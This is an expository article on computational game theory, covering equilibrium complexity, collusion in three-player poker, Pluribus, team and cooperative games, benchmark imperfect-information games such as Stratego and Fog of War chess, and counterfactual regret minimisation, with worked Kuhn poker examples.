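The random equilibrium doesn't guarantee its payoff either. Player 2 can go to B every time and still average 2/3, while player 1's average falls to 1/3. To guarantee 2/3, player 1 would have to go to A exactly a third of the time, a strategy that is not part of any equilibrium. Exploitability is also less useful here, because an opponent who hurts player 1 as much as possible may give up points to do it. Researchers instead measure the Nash gap, the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy alone.

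### Why equilibria become hard to find

The linear program for Kuhn poker relies on player 2's best response also being the worst one for player 1. With general payoffs this no longer holds, and no one knows a polynomial-time method for finding an equilibrium. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist for the same reason that a path with a beginning and no loops must have an end, but following the path may take exponentially many steps. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every other problem in the class.

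Finding an equilibrium can't be NP-complete in the usual sense, because NP consists of yes-or-no questions and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes (*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, 2011). But finding a particular equilibrium, such as the one with the highest payoff for a given player, is NP-hard (*Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, 2008).

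Accepting an approximate equilibrium makes the problem easier only if the approximation can be rough. Chen and colleagues proved that the problem remains PPAD-complete even if the permitted error shrinks only polynomially as the game grows.

Three-player zero-sum games are no easier to solve than two-player games in general. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a dummy player who has only one action and receives −(*u*₁ + *u*₂). In the café game, the dummy loses three points when the friends meet and gets nothing when they don't. The dummy makes no decisions, so the friends' equilibria are the same as before. A fast algorithm for three-player zero-sum games would therefore solve every two-player game quickly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already noticed that an extra player can make any game zero-sum.

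A third player can make equilibria harder to compute. Nash found three-player games with whole-number payoffs in which every equilibrium involves irrational probabilities, so a program that calculates with fractions can only approximate these equilibria. *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* (2020) proves that deciding whether a three-player zero-sum game has more than one equilibrium is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

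### Collusion

*A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, by Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, studies a version of Kuhn poker with a third player and a fourth card. It describes a family of equilibria in which one player can shift winnings from a second player to the third without leaving the family. A player can therefore follow an equilibrium exactly and still earn less because of an opponent's choice that doesn't change the opponent's own winnings. The game is still a test case for new algorithms, including the one in *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026).

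The assumption of non-cooperative play also starts to matter with a third player. When two players have exactly opposed interests, any deal that helps one hurts the other, but two of three players can gain by cooperating at the expense of the third.

Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a dollar. If everyone chooses at random, all three average zero. But suppose players 1 and 2 secretly agree on a list of random coin flips before the game and both follow it. They always match, while player 3 differs from them half the time and loses an average of one dollar a round. If players 1 and 2 randomised separately, no pair of strategies would guarantee them a combined average above zero.

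This alliance doesn't need an enforcer, because either ally would lose money by breaking the agreement as long as player 3 chooses at random. Ruling out binding agreements is therefore not enough to prevent collusion, so the theory also needs the assumption that players randomise independently.

In *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies*, Farina, Celli and colleagues (2020) calculated how much two colluding players can win in small three-player poker games if they plan beforehand but exchange no signals during play. Without collusion, any two of three equally good players would average zero over all the seats. A colluding pair wins an average of about 0.008 chips a hand in four-card Kuhn poker, and about 0.30 and 0.88 in two versions of Leduc. These figures assume that the third player knows about the alliance and responds as well as possible.

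The plans can be fairly simple. In the version of Leduc where the pair averages 0.30, choosing at random among three prepared pairs of strategies earns between 89% and 96% of the maximum, depending on the third player's seat.

### Pluribus

In 2019 Pluribus became the first program to beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It first computed a rough strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint, by playing against itself (Brown and Sandholm, 2019, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*). It did this using regret minimisation, covered in a later section, on a simplified version of the game that allowed between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices of the time.

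Pluribus mostly followed the blueprint in the first of the four betting rounds and searched for a better strategy in later ones. The search looked only a limited distance ahead, and modelled each player as choosing among four strategies from there on: the blueprint, or a version of it that folded, called or raised more often.

Thirteen professionals, each of whom had won at least $1 million at poker, took turns playing against Pluribus in groups of five. Over 10,000 hands in 12 days, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or about $5 with a big blind of $100. The standard error was 25 thousandths, even after a statistical correction that removed much of the luck. The result is good evidence that Pluribus was winning (*p* = 0.028), but only a rough estimate of its margin.

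In a second experiment, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies won an average of 0.032 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.015. Of the two players' losses, only Elias's was statistically significant on its own.

Brown and Sandholm asked the professionals not to collude, which is against the rules of poker anyway, and paid them from a fixed pool according to their results, so that one professional's gain came at the others' expense. The copies of Pluribus could not collude deliberately either, because they did not know who they were playing against and did not adapt. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how Pluribus would fare against an alliance.

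With more than two players, Pluribus's training method guarantees that, in the long run, a player's average result during training is at least as good as any single fixed strategy would have achieved against the same opponents. It does not guarantee that the resulting strategies form an equilibrium. Even if they did, equilibrium play would not protect Pluribus against five opponents.

Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far from the others as possible. The players are in equilibrium whenever they are evenly spaced, and there are infinitely many ways to space them evenly. If each player computes an equilibrium separately, their points will probably not be evenly spaced. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat people consistently rather than to reach an equilibrium. Poker probably suits this approach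 because most players fold early, which leaves few chances to help or harm a third player.

### Partners who cannot talk

Partners who share every payoff and all their information are effectively one player. For this reason, Brown and Sandholm treat Dota 2, a video game played by two teams of five, as a two-player game. Bridge is different because the rules forbid the two defenders from privately telling each other what they hold. In dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two "peasants" play against a "landlord", the peasants can cooperate only through the cards they play.

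Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, treat such a team as a single player with imperfect recall, who forgets one defender's cards when acting for the other. Randomising separately at each decision can be worse for this player than choosing a whole plan at random, as it was for the player who had to make the same secret choice twice. A team can choose a whole plan by randomly picking a joint plan before the game.

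Finding the best joint plan is NP-hard. Farina and colleagues note that it is hard even to find a team's best response to an opponent whose strategy is fixed and known. Carminati and colleagues convert the team game into an equivalent game with perfect recall, which ordinary methods can solve. If the original game has *H* histories and at most *b* actions per decision, the size of their representation is at most proportional to *H*(*b* + 1)^(*k*+1), where *k* measures how much the partners' information differs. This works well when *k* is small, but in bridge *k* is large because each defender starts with 13 cards that the other can't see.

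If partners can't share a random plan, the difficulty depends on the number of opponents. In *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium between two teams of two is PPAD-complete, so the problem is as hard as it is for games with arbitrary payoffs, although the teams' interests are exactly opposed. Against a single opponent, a team's equilibrium is easier to approximate. The team's best equilibrium then has a unique value, which *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) presents as a remedy for the problem of choosing among equilibria, but that equilibrium is hard to compute.

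These results concern the worst case, and programs can still play team games well. Ataraxos, for instance, beat the best earlier programs at dou dizhu without any guarantee of finding the best joint plan.

Hanabi has no opponents, but its players still face the selection problem. They can give only limited hints about each other's cards, so experienced groups agree on conventions that give a hint a second meaning. One group might take "this card is red" to mean "play it now", while another takes it to mean "keep it". Either convention works if everyone follows it, but a player who takes the hint to mean "play it now" when the partner meant "keep it" may play the wrong card and lose the team a life.

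Two programs can therefore score well with copies of themselves but badly with each other. A group can also get stuck with a poor convention, because nobody gains by abandoning it alone. Bridge partners rely on conventions too, but they have to explain theirs to their opponents.

### Diplomacy and human conventions

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their written orders at the same time. They can promise each other anything, but the rules don't bind them to their promises. Diplomacy is therefore non-cooperative in the modern sense, although players rarely do well without allies.

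In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program called DORA through self-play, without data from human games, and it reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy. When they trained a program the same way for the seven-player game without negotiation, its strategy was incompatible with those of programs that had learned from human play. The researchers took this as strong evidence that Diplomacy has several equilibria, and suggested that self-play alone might not be enough to reach superhuman strength.

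Later programs used a model of human behaviour to find strategies that work with people. If *τ* is a strategy that imitates human players, the program chooses the strategy *π* that maximises

*u*(*π*) − *λ* · KL(*π*, *τ*),

where *u* is the expected payoff and KL measures how far *π* departs from *τ*. A large *λ* keeps the program close to human habits, while a small one lets it pursue its own payoff more freely. Meta's Cicero combined this approach with a language model that negotiated in English. In 40 online games in 2022, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. In two-player poker, by contrast, a program can become superhuman without ever seeing a human play.

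### Games that are almost constant-sum

Some familiar games are almost constant-sum. If the house takes *f* chips (*f* < 1) from the winner in Kuhn poker whenever a player calls a bet, the players' payoffs add up to −*f* after a call and to zero otherwise.

When player 1 has checked the queen and player 2 bets, calling now wins only 2 − *f* from the jack. Player 1 is indifferent between calling and folding if

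[*b*(2 − *f*) − 2] / (1 + *b*) = −1, which gives *b* = 1/(3 − *f*).

Player 2 therefore bluffs with slightly more than a third of the jacks. This makes checking the king better for player 1 than betting it, because a check gives player 2 a chance to bluff. Once player 1 stops betting kings, any bet would have to be a bluff and player 2 would call it, so player 1 stops bluffing too. Even a tiny fee thus makes player 1 always check at the start, whereas without the fee player 1 can bluff with any fraction of jacks from zero to a third.

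A small fee can change a strategy completely, but it weakens the guarantee only by a limited amount. Suppose the players are in equilibrium and their total payoff varies by at most *δ*. If player 2 switches strategy, player 2's payoff can't rise, so player 1's can fall by at most the drop in the total. Player 1 is therefore guaranteed at least the equilibrium payoff minus *δ*. This guarantee is useful if *δ* is small compared with the stakes, but it is worthless in the café game, where *δ* is 3.

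League points are further from constant-sum. Football leagues usually award three points for a win and one for a draw, so a match is worth three points in total if someone wins but only two if it is drawn. Suppose a match is level and both teams can either settle for a draw or take risks that make a draw impossible. If one team would then win 55% of the time and the other 45%, they would average 1.65 and 1.35 points, so both prefer the risk. Two teams that meet twice also earn more by winning one match each than by drawing both, so they have a reason to collude. Sokota and colleagues avoided this problem in Ataraxos's Stratego match by paying Niemeijer $100 for a win and $50 for a draw.

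In a poker tournament, the chips are constant-sum, but a hand between two players can lower the expected prize of both. Suppose three players have equal stacks, the prizes are $50, $30 and $20, and a player's chance of finishing first is proportional to their chips. Each player's expected prize is $33.33. If two of them bet all their chips on an even chance, the loser gets $20 and the winner's expected prize rises to $43.33, for an average of $31.67. The third player's expected prize rises by $3.33 without playing the hand. To break even, a player needs about a 57% chance of winning the bet.

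Programs can still look for equilibria in such games and check how close they have come. In *When Are We Near Nash?* (October 2026), Li and Huang tested 16 regret-minimising methods on versions of Leduc in which tied players get back less than half of what they bet.

These methods play many rounds and output each player's average strategy, but playing those averages can give very different results from the rounds. In the café game, suppose the friends go to A together in half the rounds and to B together in the other half. Each earns 1.5 per round on average. Always going to their own favourite would have earned them 1, so each has a regret of −0.5. Under the average strategies, each friend independently chooses each café half the time, so they meet only half the time and average 0.75. Either could then gain 0.25 by always going to their favourite.

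Li and Huang prove that in any two-player game this possible gain equals the regret plus the payoff lost through averaging, here −0.5 + (1.5 − 0.75) = 0.25. In a zero-sum game, the two players' averaging terms cancel when their gains are added, but in other games they have to be measured. The method uses totals recorded during training to calculate a certificate, which is an upper limit on the Nash gap, and keeps the strategies with the smallest certificate.

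This procedure found strategies with a Nash gap of at most 0.00001 in 57 of 64 games, the same number as measuring the exact gap at every checkpoint. It succeeded in 59 of 64 new games and then in 57 of another 64. A rival method that learns from training games has a reported success rate of 96%, but that figure comes from measuring the exact gap throughout each run and keeping the lowest.

The certificate does not save computation in games this small. Checking it takes about as much computation as measuring the gap directly, and recording the totals made training 28% slower. In three-player Leduc, the certificate also has to allow for correlation between the opponents, because averaging makes players whose actions were correlated appear independent. It confirmed a gap of less than three millionths in that game, although the methods are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with three players.

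## Benchmark games and how much each one hides

There are four common ways to measure the size of an imperfect-information game. A game can be enormous by one measure and small by another, and each measure matters to different methods. Kuhn poker is tiny by all four:

| Measure | Kuhn poker | What a large number makes expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Histories in the whole game | 55 | Visiting the whole tree, for instance to compute an exact best response |
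| Information sets | 12 | Storing a strategy, and regret minimisation, which keeps running totals for every information set |
| Histories in one information set | 2 | Listing or sampling the hidden facts during play |
| Histories in one common-knowledge set | 6 | Subgame solving in its standard form |

A common-knowledge set is the smallest set of histories that every player knows contains the true one, knows that every other player knows this, and so on. In *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, Zhang and Sandholm (2021) define it by linking any two histories that some player cannot tell apart. The set contains every history that a chain of links can reach from the true one. Right after the deal in Kuhn poker, for example, if player 1 has the jack, player 1 cannot tell whether player 2 has the queen or the king. If player 2 has the king, player 2 cannot tell whether player 1 has the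 jack or the queen. Links like these connect all six possible deals.

Zhang and Sandholm invented a variant of matching pennies in which the last two measures differ greatly. Chance picks a whole number from 1 to *N*, which affects the payoffs. Player 1 learns only whether it is 1, one of {2, 3}, one of {4, 5} and so on, while player 2 learns only whether it is one of {1, 2}, one of {3, 4} and so on. Suppose the number is 4. Player 1 thinks it could be 5. If it were 5, player 2 would think it could be 6, and so on up to *N*. If *N* is a million, each player has narrowed the number down to at most two possibilities, but the common-knowledge set contains all one million.

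In most versions of poker, this set is the same as the public state, which contains all the histories that fit what everyone has observed. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* describes an unusual deal in which the public state is larger.

### Why tree size is a poor guide

Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted the histories in three versions of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em from the Annual Computer Poker Competition:

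| Years | Big blind | Starting money | Histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 | $2 | $1,000 | 7 × 10⁷⁵ |
| 2009 | $2 | $400 | 1 × 10⁵¹ |
| From 2010 | $100 | $20,000 | 6 × 10¹⁶⁴ |

The last two are nearly the same game. Players start with 200 big blinds in both, but the later version divides the money into units 50 times smaller, which allows many more bet sizes. The extra bet sizes multiplied the number of histories by more than 10¹¹³, but the number of possible hands remained 1,326. Johanson expects little benefit from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet when players have $20,000.

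Go has an even larger tree, with about 10³⁶⁰ histories (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*). But Go hides no information, and programs mastered it before no-limit hold'em.

One game can have more histories than another but fewer information sets. Rudolph and colleagues use a version of Liar's Dice in which each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice. The players take turns making claims about all four dice, such as "two dice show a four", until one calls the other a liar. There are 20 possible claims, and each must outrank the one before, so any selection of claims can occur in only one order. That makes 2²⁰ sequences, or about a million. A player knows the sequence and their own roll, which has 15 possibilities if the order of the dice doesn't matter, so there are 15.7 million information sets. Including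 the opponent's roll gives 236 million histories.

Phantom tic-tac-toe has 19.9 billion histories, 84 times as many as Liar's Dice, but only 6 million information sets. An information set in Liar's Dice contains 15 histories, while one in phantom tic-tac-toe contains more than 3,000 on average.

For regret minimisation, the number of information sets matters more than the number of histories. Limit hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes, has 3.2 × 10¹⁷ histories and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ information sets. Merging hands that differ only by an irrelevant swap of suits reduces the information sets to 1.4 × 10¹³. The standard method stores two numbers for every action at each remaining information set. Johanson calculated that this would take 523 terabytes of memory.

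A program that searches during play can ignore most of the game tree, but it must account for the hands the players might hold. Before any shared cards appear in hold'em, one player can have any of 1,326 hands and the other any of 1,225 from the remaining cards, so the common-knowledge set contains about 1.6 million combinations (1,326 × 1,225). Zhang and Sandholm note that poker-specific shortcuts reduce the work to roughly what a set of a thousand combinations would require.

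### The games

The table below describes the main test games. The information-set counts for the small games come from Rudolph and colleagues, and the figures for Stratego, dou dizhu and Hanabi come from Sokota and colleagues. The deal counts include every player's cards, so they are larger than any one player's information set.

| Game | Rules in brief | Amount hidden | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
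| Leduc hold'em | One private card each and one shared card, from a deck of six; two rounds of betting | At most five possible cards for the opponent | Bluffing, in a game small enough to solve exactly |
| Liar's Dice | Players roll in secret and make rising claims about all the dice | 15 possible rolls; 15.7 million information sets | Bluffing over a long series of public claims |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | Tic-tac-toe without seeing the opponent's marks | About 6 million information sets | Hidden moves |
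| Dark Hex, three by three | Each player tries to connect two opposite sides without seeing the other's stones | About 6 million information sets | Hidden moves, with no draws |
| Limit hold'em, two players | Two private cards each, five shared cards, fixed bet sizes | 1,326 hands; common-knowledge sets of up to 1.6 million | Hidden cards in a game that people play |
| No-limit hold'em, two players | The same, with almost any bet size | The same | A huge choice of actions |
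| Fog of War chess | Chess in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those can move to | Information sets can reach 10⁹, common-knowledge sets 10¹⁸ | Knowledge that players gain and lose |
| Stratego | Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag | Over 10³³ arrangements | Secrets that the opponent chooses |
| Barrage Stratego | Stratego with eight pieces each | Far fewer arrangements | Bluffing and risk in short games |
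| Generals.io | Players expand across a grid and try to capture the enemy base | Everything beyond the cells next to a player's territory | Fog combined with simultaneous moves |
| Dou dizhu | Two peasants race a landlord to get rid of their cards | Over 3 × 10²⁴ deals | Teammates who cannot share what they know |
| Hanabi | Players see every hand but their own and give limited hints | Over 5 × 10²⁷ deals with five players | Cooperation without an opponent |

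Leduc is convenient, but it is a poor substitute for a large game. Rudolph and colleagues point out that a program can do well in it by learning precise probabilities for a few recurring situations. In a large game, a program has to play well in situations it has never encountered.

Researchers study two other versions of chess with hidden information. Kriegspiel, invented in 1899 and based on a Prussian army war game, hides all of the opponent's pieces, and an umpire tells players whether the moves they try are legal. In reconnaissance blind chess, players choose a small area of the board to look at before each move.

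Bridge hides a lot of information at the start but soon reveals much of it. A player who sees only their own 13 cards faces about 8 × 10¹⁶ possible deals. After the first card is played and the declarer's partner lays down their hand, the declarer faces only about five million, even before drawing any conclusions from the bidding. In mahjong, each player faces three opponents with concealed tiles, and most of the remaining tiles lie face down.

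### Different kinds of hiding

In poker and Liar's Dice, the hidden information comes from chance, and every action is public. The deck or the dice determine the initial probabilities, and the set of possible hands can only shrink during play. Each player also knows exactly what the other cannot see.

In Stratego, the hidden information is the opponent's arrangement of pieces. The opponent chooses this arrangement instead of drawing it at random, so a player has to estimate how the opponent tends to set up, and has to vary their own arrangement too. When play starts, a player's information set contains all of the opponent's possible arrangements, about 10³³. The common-knowledge set contains every pair of arrangements, about 10⁶⁶. Perolat and colleagues give 10⁶⁶ as the number for each player, but that figure fits both players' arrangements combined.

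What a Stratego player learns remains true. A battle reveals both pieces, and a piece that moves cannot be a bomb or the flag.

In phantom tic-tac-toe and Dark Hex, nothing is hidden at the start, and uncertainty grows as each player makes moves that the other cannot see. A player learns about the opponent's marks by trying to use an occupied cell. Under the classical rules, the player then picks another cell, but under the "abrupt" rules, the player loses the turn. This change reduces the value of three-by-three Dark Hex to the first player from 1, a certain win, to 0.38, and increases the number of information sets from 6 million to 27 million.

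These games have almost no public information, which makes subgame solving nearly useless. If players publicly know only how many turns have passed, the common-knowledge set includes almost everything that could have happened by then. Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* that in a game with no public information, solving the subgame means solving the entire game.

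In Fog of War chess, players can lose information they have gained. A bishop may reveal an enemy queen on one turn, but the queen can move out of sight on the next. According to *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, the number of positions a player considers possible can rise from hundreds to millions and fall back to hundreds within a few moves. If an enemy piece blocks a pawn, the pawn's owner learns that the square is occupied but not which piece is there.

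The largest sets come from a deliberately uncooperative game. Suppose both sides advance every pawn until the pawns block one another, then shuffle their other pieces around their own first three ranks. Each side has 24 squares for eight pieces. One bishop has 12 light squares to choose from and the other has 12 dark ones. The king, queen, two knights and two rooks go on the remaining 22 squares, which gives

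12 × 12 × (22 × 21 × 20 × 19 × 18 × 17) / 4 ≈ 2 × 10⁹

arrangements. The division by four is there because swapping the two knights or the two rooks changes nothing. Neither player can see the other's arrangement, so an information set can contain at least 2 × 10⁹ positions and a common-knowledge set at least the square of that, about 4 × 10¹⁸. These figures count positions, and counting histories would make them larger still.

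Real games hide much less because both players try to find out where the other's pieces are. Over 1,000 games, the program Obscuro had an average of 17,264 possible positions to consider. It can therefore keep a full list of them in memory, but not the common-knowledge set.

Generals.io combines fog with simultaneous moves, but a public scoreboard shows each player's total army and territory (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*). Capturing a neutral castle, for example, uses up 40 to 50 army units, so a sudden drop of that size in an unseen opponent's army total suggests that they have just captured one.

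### How unrelated chess positions become linked

Suppose White opens a game of Fog of War chess by moving a pawn to a3, and Black replies by moving a pawn to a6. Neither player can see the other's move. Two links lead to a position in which both moves are different:

1. The true position has pawns on a3 and a6. White cannot rule out that Black moved a pawn to h6 instead.
2. If Black had moved to h6, Black could not rule out that White had moved a pawn to h3.

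The chain ends at a position with pawns on h3 and h6. Both players know this is not the actual position, because each remembers their own move. But White does not know that Black knows this. If Black had moved to h6, Black would choose the next move with h3 in mind, and White's best move may depend on that choice. A program that solves White's problem in the standard way therefore has to include a position that White knows is impossible.

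Chains become longer when the players can see some of each other's pieces. Consider these two positions:

- 1. Nc3 g5 2. Nh3 d5
- 1. Nf3 e5 2. h3 Qh4

In both positions, White's knights attack the two pieces that Black has moved, so White knows the whole position. Yet the two positions are in the same common-knowledge set. A computer search found that the shortest chain between them has nine links. If the first position is the true one, everyone knows that the second is not, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on for eight levels, but not for a ninth. After two moves by each side, no two positions in the same common-knowledge set are more than ten links apart.

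A program may not be able to check efficiently whether two such positions are linked. *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games* (Solinas, Rebstock and colleagues, 2023) proves that a related problem is intractable in general. In its example, one player secretly sets a row of switches, and the game announces random true clues, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". Finding even one history that fits the clues means solving 3-SAT, a standard problem for which no fast general method is known.

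The possible deals are easier to list in most card games. In poker, a program can list every pair of hands that contains none of the visible cards. Trick-taking games are harder because the play adds restrictions. A player who fails to follow a heart has no hearts left, so the program must exclude every deal in which that player still holds one.

### Where each game stands in December 2026

In the table below, "solved" means that a computer has found a strategy with almost no exploitability, and "superhuman" means that a program has beaten the best human players available.

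| Game | Status |
|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em, and the small versions of Liar's Dice, phantom tic-tac-toe and Dark Hex | Solved |
| Limit hold'em, two players | Solved for practical purposes |
| No-limit hold'em, two players | Superhuman, not solved |
| Fog of War chess | Superhuman, not solved |
| Stratego and Barrage Stratego | Superhuman, not solved |
| Generals.io | Superhuman one against one; open for teams and free-for-all |
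| Dou dizhu | Programs have beaten earlier programs; open against the best humans |
| Hanabi | Very strong with copies of the same program; open with unfamiliar partners |
| Kriegspiel | Open |
| Reconnaissance blind chess | No strong human players to compare with |

For the small games, Rudolph and colleagues' software computes exact exploitability in less than two minutes. In limit hold'em, the remaining exploitability is too small to detect in a lifetime of play. In Stratego, however, computing a best response is intractable, so even a superhuman program may have undiscovered weaknesses.

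Progress has been fastest in the games that hide the most. In 2022 Perolat and colleagues' program DeepNash ranked third among human Stratego players on the Gravon website, but the best humans were still ahead. *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) reports that another program, Ataraxos, has since overtaken them. In Generals.io, the program in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (Straka and Schmid, 2025) won only about 10% of its games against the top five players. Its successor came first in the one-against-one rankings a year later.

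The results in dou dizhu and Hanabi are harder to interpret. Sokota and colleagues compared their dou dizhu program with other programs rather than with champions. In Hanabi, they achieved the best results so far at every player count from two to five, but only with copies of the same program as partners.

Results in bridge and mahjong are also incomplete. In 2022 the bridge program NooK outscored eight champions, but only at playing out a fixed contract, with no bidding. The mahjong program Suphx ranked above 99.99% of rated players on the Tenhou website in 2020, but that ranking doesn't show that it could beat the best players in a match.

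## Solving a game by minimising regret

A program that minimises regret plays a game against itself many times and gradually shifts towards the actions that would have scored higher. It stores only a few running totals for each information set and works without solving a linear program for the whole game. Researchers used this approach to solve limit hold'em and to compute the blueprint for Pluribus.

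### Regret matching

A player's regret for an action is how much more they would have earned by always taking it than by playing as they did. In 2000 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published regret matching, a simple rule for choosing actions based on regret. The player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret, treating negative regrets as zero. If no regret is positive, the player chooses every action with equal probability.

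Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, apply the rule to rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a throw. Suppose a player throws rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. On the next throw, the player chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. The table adds two more rounds, with numbers in the order rock, paper, scissors:

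| Player throws | Opponent throws | New regrets | Total regrets | Next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| Scissors | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| Paper | Paper | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 3, 3 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |

The probabilities jump around, but the average regret per round has to shrink. Let *R*ₐ be the total regret for action *a*, with negative totals set to zero. Let *r*ₐ be the regret that the next round adds, measured against the player's average payoff rather than a single throw. The values of *r*ₐ average zero under the player's own probabilities, which are proportional to *R*ₐ. The sum of *R*ₐ*r*ₐ is therefore zero, and

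Σ(*R*ₐ + *r*ₐ)² = Σ*R*ₐ² + Σ*r*ₐ².

With *n* actions and payoffs that span a range of Δ, the last term is at most *n*Δ². After *T* rounds, no total can exceed Δ√(*nT*), so the average regret is at most Δ√*n*/√*T*. This bound holds however the opponent plays.

### From low regret to equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, if each player's average regret is at most *e*, their average strategies form a 2*e*-equilibrium, so neither player can gain more than 2*e* by switching strategy.

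To prove this, let *x*ₖ and *y*ₖ be the two players' strategies in round *k*, written as sequence weights so that player 1's payoff *u*(*x*, *y*) is linear in each. Let *x̄* and *ȳ* be the averages of these strategies over all rounds, and *V* the average of *u*(*x*ₖ, *y*ₖ). Because *u* is linear, any fixed strategy *x* would have averaged *u*(*x*, *ȳ*) against player 2's actual play. The two regret limits therefore say that

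- *u*(*x*, *ȳ*) ≤ *V* + *e* for every *x*;
- −*u*(*x̄*, *y*) ≤ −*V* + *e* for every *y*, or equivalently *u*(*x̄*, *y*) ≥ *V* − *e*.

Setting *y* = *ȳ* in the second line gives *V* ≤ *u*(*x̄*, *ȳ*) + *e*. Combining this with the first line gives *u*(*x*, *ȳ*) ≤ *u*(*x̄*, *ȳ*) + 2*e*, so player 1 gains at most 2*e* by switching. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that player 2 also gains at most 2*e*. The two players' possible gains also add up to at most 2*e*, so the exploitability, which is their average, is at most *e*.

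The proof relies on constant-sum scoring when it writes player 2's payoff as −*u*, so the same *V* appears in both lines. Without constant-sum scoring, a player with low regret may still gain by abandoning their average strategy, as each friend could in the café game despite having negative regret.

The guarantee also applies only to the average strategies. The strategies used in individual rounds can keep cycling, and Neller and Lanctot say people misunderstand this point most often.

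### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Regret matching could treat every complete plan as an action, but sequential games have far too many plans. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, avoided this in 2007 by running regret matching separately at each information set. Their method, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), starts with every action equally likely and repeats four steps:

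1. Work forwards through the tree, calculating how likely each player and chance are to make the moves that lead to each history.
2. Work backwards from the payoffs to find the counterfactual value of every action.
3. Subtract the value of the current strategy at that information set from the value of each action, and add the difference to the action's total regret.
4. Use regret matching to set the next strategy, and add the current one to the running average.

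The counterfactual value of action *a* at information set *I* is

*v*(*I*, *a*) = Σ *π*(*h*) *u*(*h*, *a*), summed over the histories *h* in *I*.

Here *u*(*h*, *a*) is the player's average payoff after taking *a* at *h*, if everyone then follows the current strategies. The weight *π*(*h*) is the probability that chance and the opponent make the moves that lead to *h*. It leaves out the probability of the player's own moves, as if the player had been trying to reach *h*.

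These weights make the local regrets add up correctly. Suppose the player switches to a fixed alternative strategy. The gain in a round is the sum, over all the player's information sets, of

(the alternative's own probability of reaching *I*) × (the average regret at *I* under the alternative's action probabilities).

The alternative strategy is the same in every round, so the probability that its choices lead to a given information set is too. The opponent's probabilities change from round to round, so the regret at each information set has to include them. Since the alternative reaches any information set with a probability of at most 1, the player's total regret cannot exceed the sum, over all information sets, of the largest positive regret at each.

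After *T* rounds, a player with *N* information sets, at most *n* actions at each and payoffs spanning a range of Δ has an average regret of at most Δ*N*√*n*/√*T*. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. In Kuhn poker, player 1 has six information sets, two actions at each and payoffs from −2 to 2, so guaranteeing an average regret of at most 0.01 takes about 11.5 million rounds. The bound is pessimistic for larger games. It implies that doubling the number of information sets requires four times as many rounds, but Zinkevich and colleagues found that twice as many were enough in their poker experiments.

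### Two rounds of Kuhn poker

Suppose player 1 has the queen and has checked, and player 2 has bet. In the first round, player 2 bets half the time with any card. Each deal has probability 1/6, so the history where player 2 has the jack and the one where player 2 has the king each have weight 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. The weight does not include player 1's own probability of checking.

- Calling is worth (2 − 2)/12 = 0.
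- Folding is worth (−1 − 1)/12 = −1/6.
- The current strategy, which does each half the time, is worth −1/12.

The regrets are +1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding, so player 1 will always call in the second round.

The same calculation for player 1's opening move with the queen gives +1/8 for betting and −1/8 for checking, because player 2 folds too often in the first round. Player 1 therefore always bets the queen in the second round, which is a mistake. Player 2 now folds the jack to a bet, calls with the king, and bets every card after a check. Betting the queen is now worth (1 − 2)/6 = −1/6, while checking and then calling is worth (2 − 2)/6 = 0.

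The total regret for checking rises by 1/6 to 1/24, while the total for betting stays at 1/8. In the third round, player 1 therefore bets the queen three quarters of the time, although at equilibrium player 1 never bets it.

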